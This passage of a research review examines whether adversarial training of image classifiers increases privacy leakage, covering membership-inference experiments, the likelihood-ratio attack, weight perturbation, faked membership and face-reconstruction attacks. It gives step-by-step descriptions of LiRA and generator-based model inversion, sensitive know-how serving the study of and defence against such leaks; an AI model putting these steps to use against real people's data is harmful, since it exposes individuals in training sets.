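Standard training fits a network to one point per image, while adversarial training also fits it to the box of points around each image. Song and colleagues compare this to adding "virtual training points" near every real one. Fitting them all takes more capacity, and a network that can do so has also stored more detail about where its training images are.

To test this, they varied the width of the CIFAR-10 network, the number of channels in its layers. Robust accuracy on the training images and membership inference accuracy both rose with width. Twice the base width was enough to fit the training images at a budget of 2/255, but a budget of 8/255 required eight times the base width.

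Song and colleagues changed only the network's width here, so the experiment shows that capacity affects the leak. Capacity alone does not produce a large leak, since the wide standard network leaked much less. Extra capacity allows adversarial training to succeed on the training images. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks also had better robust accuracy on test images, but robust overfitting still reduced that accuracy significantly at every width they tried.

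### Changing the amount of adversarial training

Song and colleagues ran two more experiments on CIFAR-10 in which they varied the amount of adversarial training. In the first, they perturbed only a share of the training images. In the second, they perturbed every image but varied the perturbation budget. The table gives robust accuracy at the budget used in training (8/255 for the standard network) and the membership advantage of the better of the two threshold attacks.

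| Share perturbed | Budget | Robust accuracy, training / test | Gap, in points | Attack accuracy | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% / 0% | 0 | 57.43% | 14.9% |
| Half | 8/255 | 75.85% / 43.23% | 32.6 | 67.20% | 34.4% |
| Three quarters | 8/255 | 88.34% / 45.66% | 42.7 | 72.22% | 44.4% |
| All | 8/255 | 96.08% / 46.61% | 49.5 | 75.67% | 51.3% |
| All | 4/255 | 99.89% / 70.03% | 29.9 | 72.43% | 44.9% |
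| All | 2/255 | 99.99% / 82.20% | 17.8 | 66.54% | 33.1% |

Perturbing a larger share of the training images increased the leak, and so did a larger perturbation budget. Perturbing all the images instead of half raised attack accuracy by more than eight points, but the generalisation gap on unaltered images stayed at 12 to 13 points, so that gap cannot explain the increase. The gap in robust accuracy did grow, mainly because more training images became robust, while robust accuracy on test images rose by only about three points.

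*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) used a different network design and also found that the robust generalisation gap widened as the perturbation budget increased from 0 to 8/255. The gap was already large at 2/255.

The gap, however, is better understood as a minimum for the leak than as a measure of its size. Perturbing three quarters of the images at 8/255 gave a gap of 42.7 points, and perturbing all of them at 4/255 gave only 29.9, yet the membership advantage was almost the same. At 2/255, the advantage was nearly twice the gap. This is probably because the network fitted practically every training image under attack with the smaller budgets, so an attacker could learn from how confident it was as well as from whether it was right.

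The experiment with certified training on a fifth of CIFAR-10 supports this explanation. As the perturbation budget increased, the leakage rose and then fell. The table shows the gap and the leakage at each budget.

| Budget | Certified accuracy, training | Certified accuracy, test | Gap, in points | Best membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 99.99% | 68.18% | 31.8 | 52.4% |
| 0.5/255 | 99.97% | 60.89% | 39.1 | 54.7% |
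| 0.75/255 | 99.85% | 54.71% | 45.1 | 57.0% |
| 1/255 | 98.61% | 50.74% | 47.9 | 54.3% |
| 1.25/255 | 95.36% | 46.70% | 48.7 | 50.8% |
| 1.5/255 | 90.19% | 44.23% | 46.0 | 45.4% |

The advantage peaked at a budget of 0.75/255, but the gap kept widening until 1.25/255. The gaps at 0.75/255 and 1.5/255 were nearly equal, yet the advantage was more than 11 points lower at 1.5/255. The model fit the training images less well at the larger budget. The verifier could no longer certify a tenth of them, and the attacker gained no advantage beyond what the gap alone provided.

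These experiments show by intervention that more adversarial training causes more leakage, as long as the network can still fit its training images. They are weaker evidence about the gap, because changing the share or the budget also changes the network's fit and confidence.

The Yale Face network provides the closest thing to a separate test of the gap. Song and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the network's outputs on perturbed images towards its outputs on unaltered ones. Robust accuracy stayed at 99% on training images and rose from 77.63% to 88.52% on test images, which halved the gap. The accuracy of the perturbed-input attack fell from 68.83% to 63.14%, while that of the attack on unaltered images barely changed, from 61.69% to 60.73%. The gap therefore seems to cause the part of the leak that perturbation reveals, but not much of the rest. The same penalty nearly eliminated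 the leak on Fashion-MNIST, but the network also underfitted there, so the result is little evidence about the gap.

### A case simple enough to solve by hand

Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, found a simple setting where robustness need not reduce privacy. In this setting, each record has d values and a label y of +1 or −1. Every value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ, so the averages of the two classes are 2μ apart. A linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight between −γ and γ, adds the results and predicts the sign of the total. Its loss on a record is −y times that total.

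Hayes measures leakage by the loss gap, which is the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records, all unaltered. Any difference between the two gives a threshold attack something to work with. For n training records and standard training,

standard loss gap = dγσ · √(2/(πn)) · exp(−nμ²/2σ²)

For adversarial training, Hayes gives

robust loss gap = dγσ · √(2/(πn)) · [ exp(−n(μ−ε)²/2σ²) + exp(−n(μ+ε)²/2σ²) − exp(−nμ²/2σ²) ]

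The second formula contains an error, which comes from a result by Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*. Let u be the average of y times one of the d values over the training records. If u is smaller in size than ε, the attacker can cancel that value's contribution, and the formula responds by reversing the sign of its weight. A weight of zero would give a lower loss under attack, as Chen and colleagues themselves find in a similar regression problem. With zero weights, the gap becomes

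corrected robust loss gap = ½ · dγσ · √(2/(πn)) · [ exp(−n(μ−ε)²/2σ²) + exp(−n(μ+ε)²/2σ²) ]

The corrected gap is exactly halfway between the standard gap and Hayes's robust gap. The correction therefore halves the difference between robust and standard training but never changes which leaks more. It also removes an oddity in Hayes's result, a negative loss gap for budgets above 2μ.

Hayes's main theorem has two parts, and both survive the correction:

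- If ε is below μ, the robust classifier has the larger loss gap whenever n > (σ²/2με) · ln((μ+ε)/(μ−ε)).
- If ε equals 2μ, the robust classifier has the smaller loss gap for every n.

Take 100 values per record, set μ, σ and γ to 1, and train on four records. The square root is then 0.399, so the standard gap is 100 × 0.399 × e^(−2), or 5.4. With ε = 0.5, the corrected robust gap is ½ × 100 × 0.399 × (e^(−0.5) + e^(−4.5)), or 12.3, more than twice as large. The same calculation for other cases gives:

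| Training records | Standard | Robust, ε = 0.5 | Robust, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4 | 48.2 | 24.6 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 12.3 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 0.007 | 1.35 | 0.003 |

With four records, the average u has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Standard training uses only the sign of u, which is wrong about 2% of the time, so almost any four records would produce nearly the same classifier. Adversarial training with ε = 0.5 also discards every value whose u falls below 0.5, which happens about 16% of the time. The leak arises because the particular records determine which values are discarded, so each record has more influence on the classifier.

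With ε = 2, adversarial training sets nearly all the weights to zero, so the classifier learns little and leaks little. This is no use as a privacy measure, because the budget equals the distance between the two class averages and an attacker could turn a typical record of one class into a typical record of the other. Hayes accepts that the perturbed records should then have a different label. Realistic budgets don't change the true label, which corresponds to ε below μ. In that range, the robust classifier leaks more once there are enough records (two in the worked case).

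More data reduces the leak from both kinds of training, but much faster for standard training. With 16 records, both gaps are small, but the robust one at ε = 0.5 is about 200 times the standard one. (Chen and colleagues studied ordinary test loss, not leakage, and found that more data can likewise widen the difference between robust and standard classifiers.)

Hayes then varied the size of the training set for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, with a budget of 8/255. Attack accuracy and the loss gap generally fell as the set grew, and fell faster for standard training, as the theory predicts. Robust networks trained on only 200 to 500 CIFAR-10 images resisted attack better than standard ones. In some cases, including one with 500 images, a larger loss gap went with lower attack accuracy, which Hayes attributes to the weakness of current attacks. Few developers would deploy an image classifier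 trained on 500 images, and robust networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 leaked more than standard ones.

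## Does a more robust model always leak more?

No, one adversarially trained network can be more robust than another and still leak less, although adversarial training usually makes a network leak more than standard training does. Many accounts merge these two comparisons. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, for example, states that leakage increases with a model's robustness. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) made the comparisons separately in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, using a stronger attack than Song and colleagues used in 2019.

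### Why average accuracy can mislead

Song and colleagues scored an attacker by its share of correct guesses, and most of their attacks applied one confidence threshold to every image. Li and colleagues object to both choices.

An attacker can do well on average without confidently identifying any member. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) showed this on a standard CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy. An attacker who guessed "member" whenever the loss was low was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most certain, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every image was a non-member, so the attacker could confidently identify only non-members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of members found at a low false-positive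 rate, such as 0.1%.

Li and colleagues also looked at which members an attacker finds. They used a memorisation score that the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman had defined. For a record x with label y in a training set D,

memorisation = P(correct on x after training on D) − P(correct on x after training on D without x)

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. If 95% of networks trained with a photograph label it correctly, but only 15% of those trained without it do, its score is 0.80. A typical photograph scores near zero because the network would label it correctly even without training on it. A high score means that the network's answer depends on having been trained on that photograph, which puts the photograph at greater risk.

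On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues found that attacks that apply a single threshold to confidence or loss were less likely to identify members with higher memorisation scores, the opposite of what one would expect. Unusual images are hard to fit, so even after training on them a network is often less confident about them than about ordinary images it has never seen. An attacker who raises the threshold to avoid false positives therefore misses these members first.

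Average accuracy does not show this failure. An attack that trained a classifier on the outputs of shadow models was right 76.50% of the time, and one that adjusted for each image's difficulty was right 76.42%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the first attack found 0.32% of the members and the second found 19.09%.

*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) proposes versions of the coin-flip game that measure the risk to one person. These versions keep that person's record fixed and retrain the network with and without it.

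### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, judges each record against its own history. To test whether an image was in a network's training set, the attacker does the following:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar data, so that half of them have the image in their training set and half do not.
2. Record the confidence p that each shadow model gives to the image's correct label, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)). This stretches out the values near 0 and 1, which makes their distribution roughly normal.
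3. Fit one normal (Gaussian) curve to the values from models trained with the image and another to the values from models trained without it. Each curve needs only a mean and a variance.
4. Get the target network's confidence in the same label and convert it in the same way.
5. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve. Guess "member" if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

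Suppose the converted values for an unusual photograph average 6 in models trained with it and 2 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the target's value is 5, a confidence of 99.3%, the ratio is e^(−0.5)/e^(−4.5), or about 55, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy photograph, the averages might be 7 and 6.5, with the same standard deviation. If the target's value is 7, the confidence is higher, at 99.9%, but the ratio is only 1.13, so the attacker learns almost nothing. An attacker who used a single confidence threshold would wrongly rank the easy photograph as more likely to be a member than the unusual one.

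Membership inference works much better when the attack judges each record separately. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Carlini and colleagues identified 8.4% of the members with LiRA, which does this, and none with a single threshold on the loss. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) also reports a large improvement from setting the threshold for each record.

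The attack is demanding because the attacker needs to know how the target was trained and may have to train hundreds of networks. (Carlini and colleagues took about six minutes to train a CIFAR-10 network.) A less demanding version uses only models trained without the image and checks whether the target is unusually confident by comparison. The attacker can train those models before choosing which images to test, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% this version finds at most a fifth fewer training-set members than the full attack.

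### Comparing five training methods

Li and colleagues trained 128 networks with each method on each dataset. Each network trained on a random half of 60,000 images, so it had about 30,000 members and 30,000 non-members. Each image was in the training sets of 64 networks. They attacked ten of the networks one at a time, using the other 127 as shadow models. They used ResNet-18, a common mid-sized design, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a smaller eight-layer network for SVHN. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

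The methods included adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. In the table, the accuracy gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy on unaltered images, and robust accuracy is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Dataset and method | Training accuracy | Accuracy gap, in points | Robust accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
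|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 100.0% | 7.2 | 0% | 8.20% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 99.2% | 17.0 | 38.8% | 23.78% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 96.2% | 16.2 | 45.2% | 17.88% |
| CIFAR-10, AWP | 93.2% | 10.6 | 45.9% | 10.58% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with AWP | 91.9% | 11.4 | 48.8% | 12.43% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 100.0% | 29.7 | 0% | 34.17% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 99.5% | 48.2 | 16.9% | 68.63% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 98.0% | 49.0 | 19.7% | 60.23% |
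| CIFAR-100, AWP | 85.3% | 30.9 | 23.9% | 39.92% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES with AWP | 95.9% | 44.6 | 23.3% | 57.51% |
| SVHN, standard | 99.2% | 6.6 | 0% | 5.27% |
| SVHN, PGD | 97.9% | 11.7 | 45.2% | 10.55% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 94.3% | 11.8 | 47.4% | 10.31% |
| SVHN, AWP | 96.5% | 11.3 | 43.7% | 8.85% |
| SVHN, TRADES with AWP | 91.4% | 11.2 | 46.2% | 8.54% |

Every form of adversarial training leaked more than standard training on all three datasets. If each CIFAR-10 image were one person's file, an attacker who tested all 60,000 files would correctly identify about 2,460 of the 30,000 people whose files were used to train the standard network, and about 7,130 of the 30,000 for the PGD-trained network. In both cases, the attacker would wrongly conclude that about 30 of the other 30,000 people's files were used.

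In practice there may be far more outsiders than members. If the attacker tested three million outsiders at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly label 3,000 of them as members. With the standard network, most of the examples it labelled as members would then be outsiders, but with the PGD-trained network, about 70% would still be members.

Li and colleagues also found that memorisation scores for 5,000 CIFAR-100 images were generally higher under PGD training than under standard training. An odd picture of a camel, which standard networks already memorised, was about as exposed as before, but pictures of a raccoon and a train became much easier to detect. Much of the extra leakage therefore affects images that would have been fairly safe under standard training.

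More robustness did not always mean more leakage, however. On CIFAR-100, switching from PGD training to AWP raised robust accuracy from 16.9% to 23.9% and reduced the share of members the attacker found from 68.63% to 39.92%. These differences are many times larger than the variation between the ten target networks. On CIFAR-10, AWP also gave higher robust accuracy and less leakage than PGD training, both with ResNet-18 and with the smaller network.

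The evidence from SVHN is weaker. AWP leaked less than PGD training there but was also slightly less robust. TRADES with AWP was one point more robust than PGD training and leaked less, but it was less robust than TRADES alone. Li and colleagues' statement that the AWP methods were more robust than both PGD training and TRADES is true only of the two CIFAR datasets.

### How weight perturbation works

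Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, designed AWP to narrow the robust generalisation gap. They had noticed that the gap tends to be small when the loss is "flat", meaning that it barely rises if someone changes the network's weights a little. AWP trains for flatness directly by solving

min over θ of max over v of (1/n) · Σᵢ ( max over δ within ±ε of L(θ + v, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) )

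where v is a change to the weights. In each layer, v can be at most a fraction γ of the size of the weights. Li and colleagues set γ to 1% for AWP and to 0.5% for TRADES with AWP. A training step goes like this:

1. Perturb the batch of images with PGD, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. Find the small change to the weights that most increases the average loss on those perturbed images, and apply it.
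3. Compute the training update with the weights in this worse position.
4. Apply the update and undo the change from step 2.

PGD chooses a separate perturbation for each image, but the whole batch shares one change to the weights. With the usual settings, the extra work adds about 8% to the training time.

The main benefit of AWP is much less robust overfitting. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of a PGD-trained network peaked at 52.79% and fell to 44.44% by the end of training. With AWP, it was 54.73% at the end. Small random changes to the weights had almost no effect, and random changes large enough to flatten the loss made the network hard to train.

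Wu and colleagues did not study privacy, but flatness may explain the smaller leak. A network can fit an odd training image by tuning some weights precisely to it. AWP penalises that fit if a 1% change in the weights ruins it. Patterns that many images share are more likely to survive such a change.

### Did AWP leak less only because it fitted less?

AWP networks fit their training images less well than PGD-trained networks, and underfitting hid the leak in some of the certified networks. On CIFAR-100, training accuracy was 85.3% for AWP and 99.5% for PGD training, and the four adversarial methods rank in the same order by leakage as by training accuracy.

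That can't be the whole explanation. On SVHN, AWP had a higher training accuracy than TRADES (96.5% against 94.3%) but leaked less. On CIFAR-10, AWP also fitted the training images slightly better than TRADES with AWP and leaked slightly less, though the difference in leakage is within the variation between networks. The certified networks that leaked little were poor classifiers, while AWP had higher test accuracy than PGD training on both CIFAR datasets. AWP seems to have fitted some individual training images less closely without losing what helps on new ones.

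The choice of baseline also matters. Li and colleagues trained every network for 100 epochs (passes through the data), long enough that robust overfitting had probably set in under PGD training. A fairer test of AWP would be to stop PGD training early, once it reached the same training accuracy as AWP, and then compare how much the two networks leak. Early stopping might provide much of AWP's benefit.

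How much AWP helps also depends on the measure. On CIFAR-10, LiRA's average accuracy was 63.34% for standard training, 78.82% for PGD training and 72.13% for AWP, or membership advantages of 26.7%, 57.6% and 44.3%. By membership advantage, AWP removed less than half of the leak that PGD training had added, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it removed about 85%. AWP seems to protect mainly the members whom an attacker could otherwise identify with confidence, and to leave a weaker signal about many others. At the 0.1% rate, AWP's results also varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 3.48 points across the ten networks, so it may leak no more than standard training, or noticeably more.

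### What remains of the 2019 account

Experiments by Li and colleagues confirm Song and colleagues' main conclusion, that adversarial training leaks more than standard training. Li and colleagues had suspected that the older attacks led Song and colleagues to misleading conclusions. They also criticise average accuracy as a measure, but when LiRA is the attack, it puts the five methods in the same order as the low-false-positive measure on every dataset.

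Li and colleagues trained PGD and TRADES networks with a range of perturbation budgets. On all three datasets, LiRA tended to find a larger share of members as the budget increased, at least up to 8/255. The 2019 budget experiment showed a similar trend. Developers who raise the budget to gain robustness should therefore expect more leakage. Switching to a method that generalises better can improve both robustness and privacy, as the added penalty did for Song and colleagues' Yale Face network. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that in image reconstruction, too, adversarially trained models leak far less than their robustness would predict.

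Li and colleagues also argue that leakage depends much less on the generalisation gap than earlier work suggested. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.708 with an older confidence attack but only 0.221 with LiRA. The networks were trained with different kinds of data augmentation, such as blurring the labels or blending two images, not with adversarial training. Their average gaps ranged only from 6.7 to 7.4 points, so a strong correlation would have been hard to find.

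Among the five methods in the table, the gap predicts the leak well. Ranking the methods by gap gives the same order as ranking them by leak on CIFAR-10, and on the other two datasets only PGD training and TRADES change places. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise reports a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of test loss to training loss. But the gap predicts leakage poorly across datasets. Carlini and colleagues found CIFAR-10 networks easier to attack at very low false-positive rates than ImageNet networks, even though the gap was 10 points for the CIFAR-10 networks and 35 for the ImageNet ones.

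All these results have two limits. First, the attacker in Li and colleagues' experiments queried the networks only with crops and mirror images of each photograph, not with adversarially perturbed versions. In 2019, perturbing the image revealed extra information about several of the robust networks, so adversarial training may leak more than the table shows. Second, Li and colleagues lacked the computing power to test larger networks, and no later study appears to have repeated the comparison on them.

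### Can someone fake membership?

Auditors also use membership tests, for example to check whether a company trained a model on someone's pictures without permission. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, found that small perturbations can make non-members look like members. Their method is essentially PGD in reverse. It raises the network's confidence in the correct label as far as the perturbation budget allows, without visibly changing the picture.

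The table shows how a budget of 4/255 affects two membership tests. Each figure is an equal error rate, which is the error rate when the auditor sets the threshold so that the test misjudges members and non-members equally often. Guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

| Dataset | Loss threshold, unaltered / faked | LiRA, unaltered / faked |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42.30% / 87.60% | 36.70% / 41.85% |
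| CIFAR-100 | 15.60% / 59.80% | 12.10% / 41.00% |
| SVHN | 46.90% / 89.70% | 43.90% / 60.45% |
| CINIC-10 (CIFAR-10 plus ImageNet pictures) | 33.50% / 86.85% | 26.00% / 51.95% |

An error rate above 50% means the faked images look more like members than the real members do. LiRA did much better on CIFAR-10, probably because a change that raises the target's confidence also raises the shadow models' confidence. But it did worse than guessing on SVHN and CINIC-10.

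Gao and colleagues also found a way to detect many of the fakes. Raising the confidence moves an image to where the loss is nearly flat, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is unusually small, even compared with real members with the same confidence. On CIFAR-10, a faked image had a smaller gradient than a real member about 91% of the time. A forger who knows about this check can try to keep the gradient large, but when Gao and colleagues kept it large enough to make detection unreliable, the fakes hardly fooled LiRA any more.

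An audit is most at risk when the person who supplies the image would gain from a positive result. Someone could alter a private photograph, submit it, and accuse a company of training on it. Auditors who obtain the original file independently avoid this problem, as do researchers who measure leakage on their own data, as Li and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues did not test adversarially trained networks. Small perturbations should shift those networks' confidence less, so faking membership may be more difficult there.

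## Can an attacker reconstruct training images from a robust model?

An attacker who has a copy of a face-recognition network can often reconstruct a recognisable likeness of someone in its training data, whether or not the network is robust. It is less clear whether adversarial training makes this easier, because the answer depends on who or what judges the likeness. The evidence is more direct in federated learning, where an attacker who sees the training updates can recover individual pictures, and many more of them when the network is adversarially trained.

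### How inversion with a generative model works

An attacker who adjusts pixels freely until the target network recognises the chosen person tends to end up with meaningless patterns, so modern attacks search only among realistic faces. They use a generator, a separate network that turns a list of numbers w into a picture G(w). The attacker can train it on public photographs of other people. To reconstruct person y, the attacker then does the following:

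1. Generate many random faces and keep those to which the target gives the most confidence for y.
2. Compute how a small change to w would raise that confidence, using the gradient through both the target and the generator.
3. Change w in that direction and generate the face again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 50 times.
5. Keep the faces that the target still labels as y with high confidence after small changes such as cropping.

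Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, write the search as

min over w of [ −log P(y | G(w)) + λ · R(w) ]

where P is the target's confidence, R is a penalty for unrealistic pictures and λ sets the weight of that penalty. If the confidence rises from 1% to 90%, the first term falls from 4.6 to 0.1.

To score an attack, researchers usually train a second classifier, the evaluator, on the same private photographs. The reconstruction rate is the share of reconstructed faces that the evaluator labels as the intended person.

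### The attacker recovers a likeness

The reconstructed image is a likeness of the person, not a copy of a stored photograph, and the generator invents much of the detail. Torp, Smith and Breuer tested this in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* by training a network on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities, after deleting about 98% of the pixels from each training photograph. The reconstruction rate was still 59.2%, compared with 63.4% for a network trained on the complete photographs with about the same test accuracy.

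Each photograph had 50,176 pixels, so about 1,100 were left, slightly more than in a CIFAR-10 picture. The network could probably learn a good deal about a face from those, and the generator could fill in the rest. But the attack cannot have recovered the deleted pixels from the network, because the network never received them.

Torp and colleagues also trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it had to memorise which name went with which photograph. It reached 99.6% training accuracy, and the attack failed completely. They conclude that rote memorisation does not cause this kind of leak. The test is a little unfair, because each label covered a random mixture of people and there was no single likeness to recover. But it does show that a network can store a lot of information about individual records, which memorisation scores and membership inference detect, even when an inversion attack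 recovers nothing.

### Non-robust features and gradients that look like faces

A network can recognise a person by the shape of the nose or the position of the eyes. It can also use non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that people can't see and tiny changes destroy. Suppose one person's photographs are, on average, 2 brightness levels darker than another's across some fine pattern of pixels. A network trained in the standard way will use this difference if it helps. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can reverse the pattern, so adversarial training penalises the network for relying on it. The same attacker can't remove the contrast between an eyebrow and skin that is 60 levels lighter, so the network can keep using the eyebrow.

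Adversarial training changes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows how to alter a picture to raise the network's confidence. In a standard network, much of the gradient points towards non-robust features, so it looks like noise. In an adversarially trained network, it tends to trace the object itself, a property called perceptually aligned gradients. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer plotted the gradients of face-recognition networks during inversion, and the plots for the adversarially trained networks showed eyes, nose, mouth and the outline of the face.

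An inversion attacker should benefit from this. The generator can only produce faces, so the attacker can't use any part of the gradient that leads away from realistic faces. Smith and colleagues measured what share of the gradient's length lay in directions the generator could follow. On FaceScrub it was 14% for an undefended ResNet-152, a large image classifier, and 42% and 39% for two adversarially trained ones. Across many kinds of network, however, this measure predicted leakage poorly, explaining less than a tenth of the variation among networks left out of the fit.

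The argument also assumes that the attacker has the gradient. An attacker who sees only the network's outputs has to estimate it by changing an image slightly and observing how the outputs change. Robustness may hinder this attacker, which is why *Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes certified robustness as a defence.

### The first claim, from CIFAR-10

Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) were the first to claim, in *Robust or Private?*, that adversarial training makes inversion easier. They compared a standard VGG16, a standard wide ResNet, and a wide ResNet adversarially trained with a budget of 10/255, all on CIFAR-10. Their simplest attack used no generator. It started from a plain grey image and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise the network's score for one class, much like PGD without a limit on the size of the change.

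When the target class was "bird", the standard wide ResNet labelled the image a bird after 3 steps, while the robust one took 1,136. Such fast success doesn't help this attacker, because the resulting image is an adversarial example, which scores highly without looking like a bird. After 10,000 steps, the image's score on the standard network reached 150, against an average of 11 for the network's training images, but the image was full of repeated fragments and checkerboard patterns. The attack on the robust network produced a picture of a single bird that stood out from its background. Small meaningless changes could not fool the robust network, so the image had to resemble a bird to score highly.

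Mejia and colleagues tried two ways to keep the attack from producing adversarial examples. Reconstructing images from coarse to fine resolution improved the results for the standard networks, but the robust network's images were still clearer. They also trained a generator against each target, using CIFAR-10's validation images as examples of realistic images. Against a standard network, the generator quickly learned to add a little noise that fooled the target, so its images revealed more about the validation images than about the training data.

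They judged most of this by eye. Their one numerical test used the target network's internal features to find the training image most similar to each reconstruction, then measured the distance between the two in pixel values. The average distance was 82.4 for the robust network, 97.1 for the standard wide ResNet and 132.5 for VGG16. The robust network had the smallest distance, but it differs from the standard wide ResNet by only about 15, while the two standard networks differ by about 35, so the network's design may matter more than adversarial training. A reconstruction full of harsh patterns will also be far from every photograph in pixel values, no matter how much it reveals.

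The privacy harm is hard to see on CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 training images. The reconstructions included features common to most of a class, such as blue sky behind aeroplanes, while logos on planes and advertisements on lorries came out as blurred lines. Mejia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish extracting a particular image from extracting a general trend. The study is good evidence that robust networks give clearer pictures under simple attacks, but it is only weak evidence of what anyone could learn about a person. A later comparison of standard and robust classifiers, *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023), suggests that leakage may grow with the perturbation budget.

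### Making a network less robust on purpose

If visible features make inversion possible, a network that relies more on invisible ones should leak less. Torp and colleagues first looked for this pattern in existing defences against inversion. They tested three families:

- MID penalises an estimate of how much information the network's internal features carry about the input.
- BiDO penalises a different measure of the same dependence.
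- TL-DMI starts with a network trained on public images and retrains only its later layers on the private ones.

None of the networks was adversarially trained, so all had essentially no robust accuracy at 8/255. Torp and colleagues therefore used much smaller budgets, from 0.0025 down to 0.00001, all below one brightness level. The table shows the results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, along with a network trained by their own method.

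| Training | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0005 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.00001 | Reconstruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.8% | 89.9% | 96.0% | 88.2% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 84.7% | 92.3% | 78.0% |
| MID | 95.0% | 77.0% | 92.8% | 39.1% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 0% | 86.7% | 19.0% |
| Reversed adversarial training | 93.9% | 0% | 11.9% | 5.8% |

(Robust accuracy can slightly exceed test accuracy here because the researchers measured it on a sample of validation images.)

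Across 18 networks, a statistical model that used only test accuracy and robust accuracy at three budgets predicted the reconstruction rate to within about 4 percentage points on average. Its R² was about 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Test accuracy added almost nothing to the prediction beyond robust accuracy. However, a model with an intercept and four slopes can fit 18 networks closely partly by chance, and these networks came from only two datasets and two network designs. Torp and colleagues also left out defences that work by disrupting the attacker's gradients, because they did not expect the pattern to hold for those defences.

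A correlation like this could have other causes, so they built a training method that reduces robustness deliberately. They call it anti-adversarial training. Its objective is

min over θ of the average of [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · min over δ within ±ε of L(θ, x + δ, y′) ], with y′ ≠ y

The first term is ordinary training on the unaltered image x. For the second, the trainer picks a wrong label y′ at random, uses PGD to find a tiny perturbation that pushes the network's prediction towards y′, and trains the network to label the perturbed image y′. If the photograph shows Alice and the perturbation points to Bob, adversarial training teaches the network to answer Alice, while the reversed method teaches it to answer Bob. The network therefore learns to treat the invisible perturbation as evidence about identity. The weight λ scales the second term, and was 0.04 for the network in the table.

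Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub and randomly assigned half of them to the reversed method, which reduced the reconstruction rate from 84% to 6.5%. Chance is not a plausible explanation for such a large difference under random assignment, so the change in training caused it. The method lowers test accuracy only slightly, but it makes the network extremely easy to fool. A perturbation of 0.00001, far smaller than an ordinary image file can record, made the network in the table misclassify most images.

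It is less clear whether the identity information is gone or only harder to recover with this attack. Smith and colleagues later tried stronger versions of the attack on a network trained this way, and the rate stayed at about 6%, which makes a simple failure of the attack less likely. The experiment also shows only that making a network less robust than usual reduces leakage, not that making it more robust than usual increases leakage. Testing that requires adversarially trained networks.

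### What happens with adversarially trained faces?

Smith and colleagues ran that test, and their first results were the opposite of what the theory predicted. They adversarially trained two ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub, one with a perturbation budget of 0.01 and the other with 0.031 (about 8/255). Under the standard attack and evaluator, both leaked less than an undefended network, and the one trained with the larger budget leaked least.

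They considered two explanations. The attack might have stopped too early, or the evaluator might have failed to recognize what the attack recovered. To check the first, they replaced the attack's loss function and raised its initial learning rate from 0.005 to 0.05. One of the new losses, negative label smoothing, keeps optimizing towards the target person even when the network's confidence is close to 100%. To check the second, they adversarially trained a new evaluator at 0.031 and used it to score the same saved pictures.

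The table gives the reconstruction rates. "Best attack" means the highest rate from the standard attack and two adapted ones, chosen separately for each evaluator. The undefended network is different from the one in the previous table, so its figures differ slightly.

| ResNet-152 on FaceScrub | Test accuracy | Standard attack, standard evaluator | Standard attack, robust evaluator | Best attack, standard evaluator | Best attack, robust evaluator |
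|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 46.3% | 96.9% | 76.4% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.01 | 92.8% | 67.6% | 93.4% | 84.2% | 97.0% |
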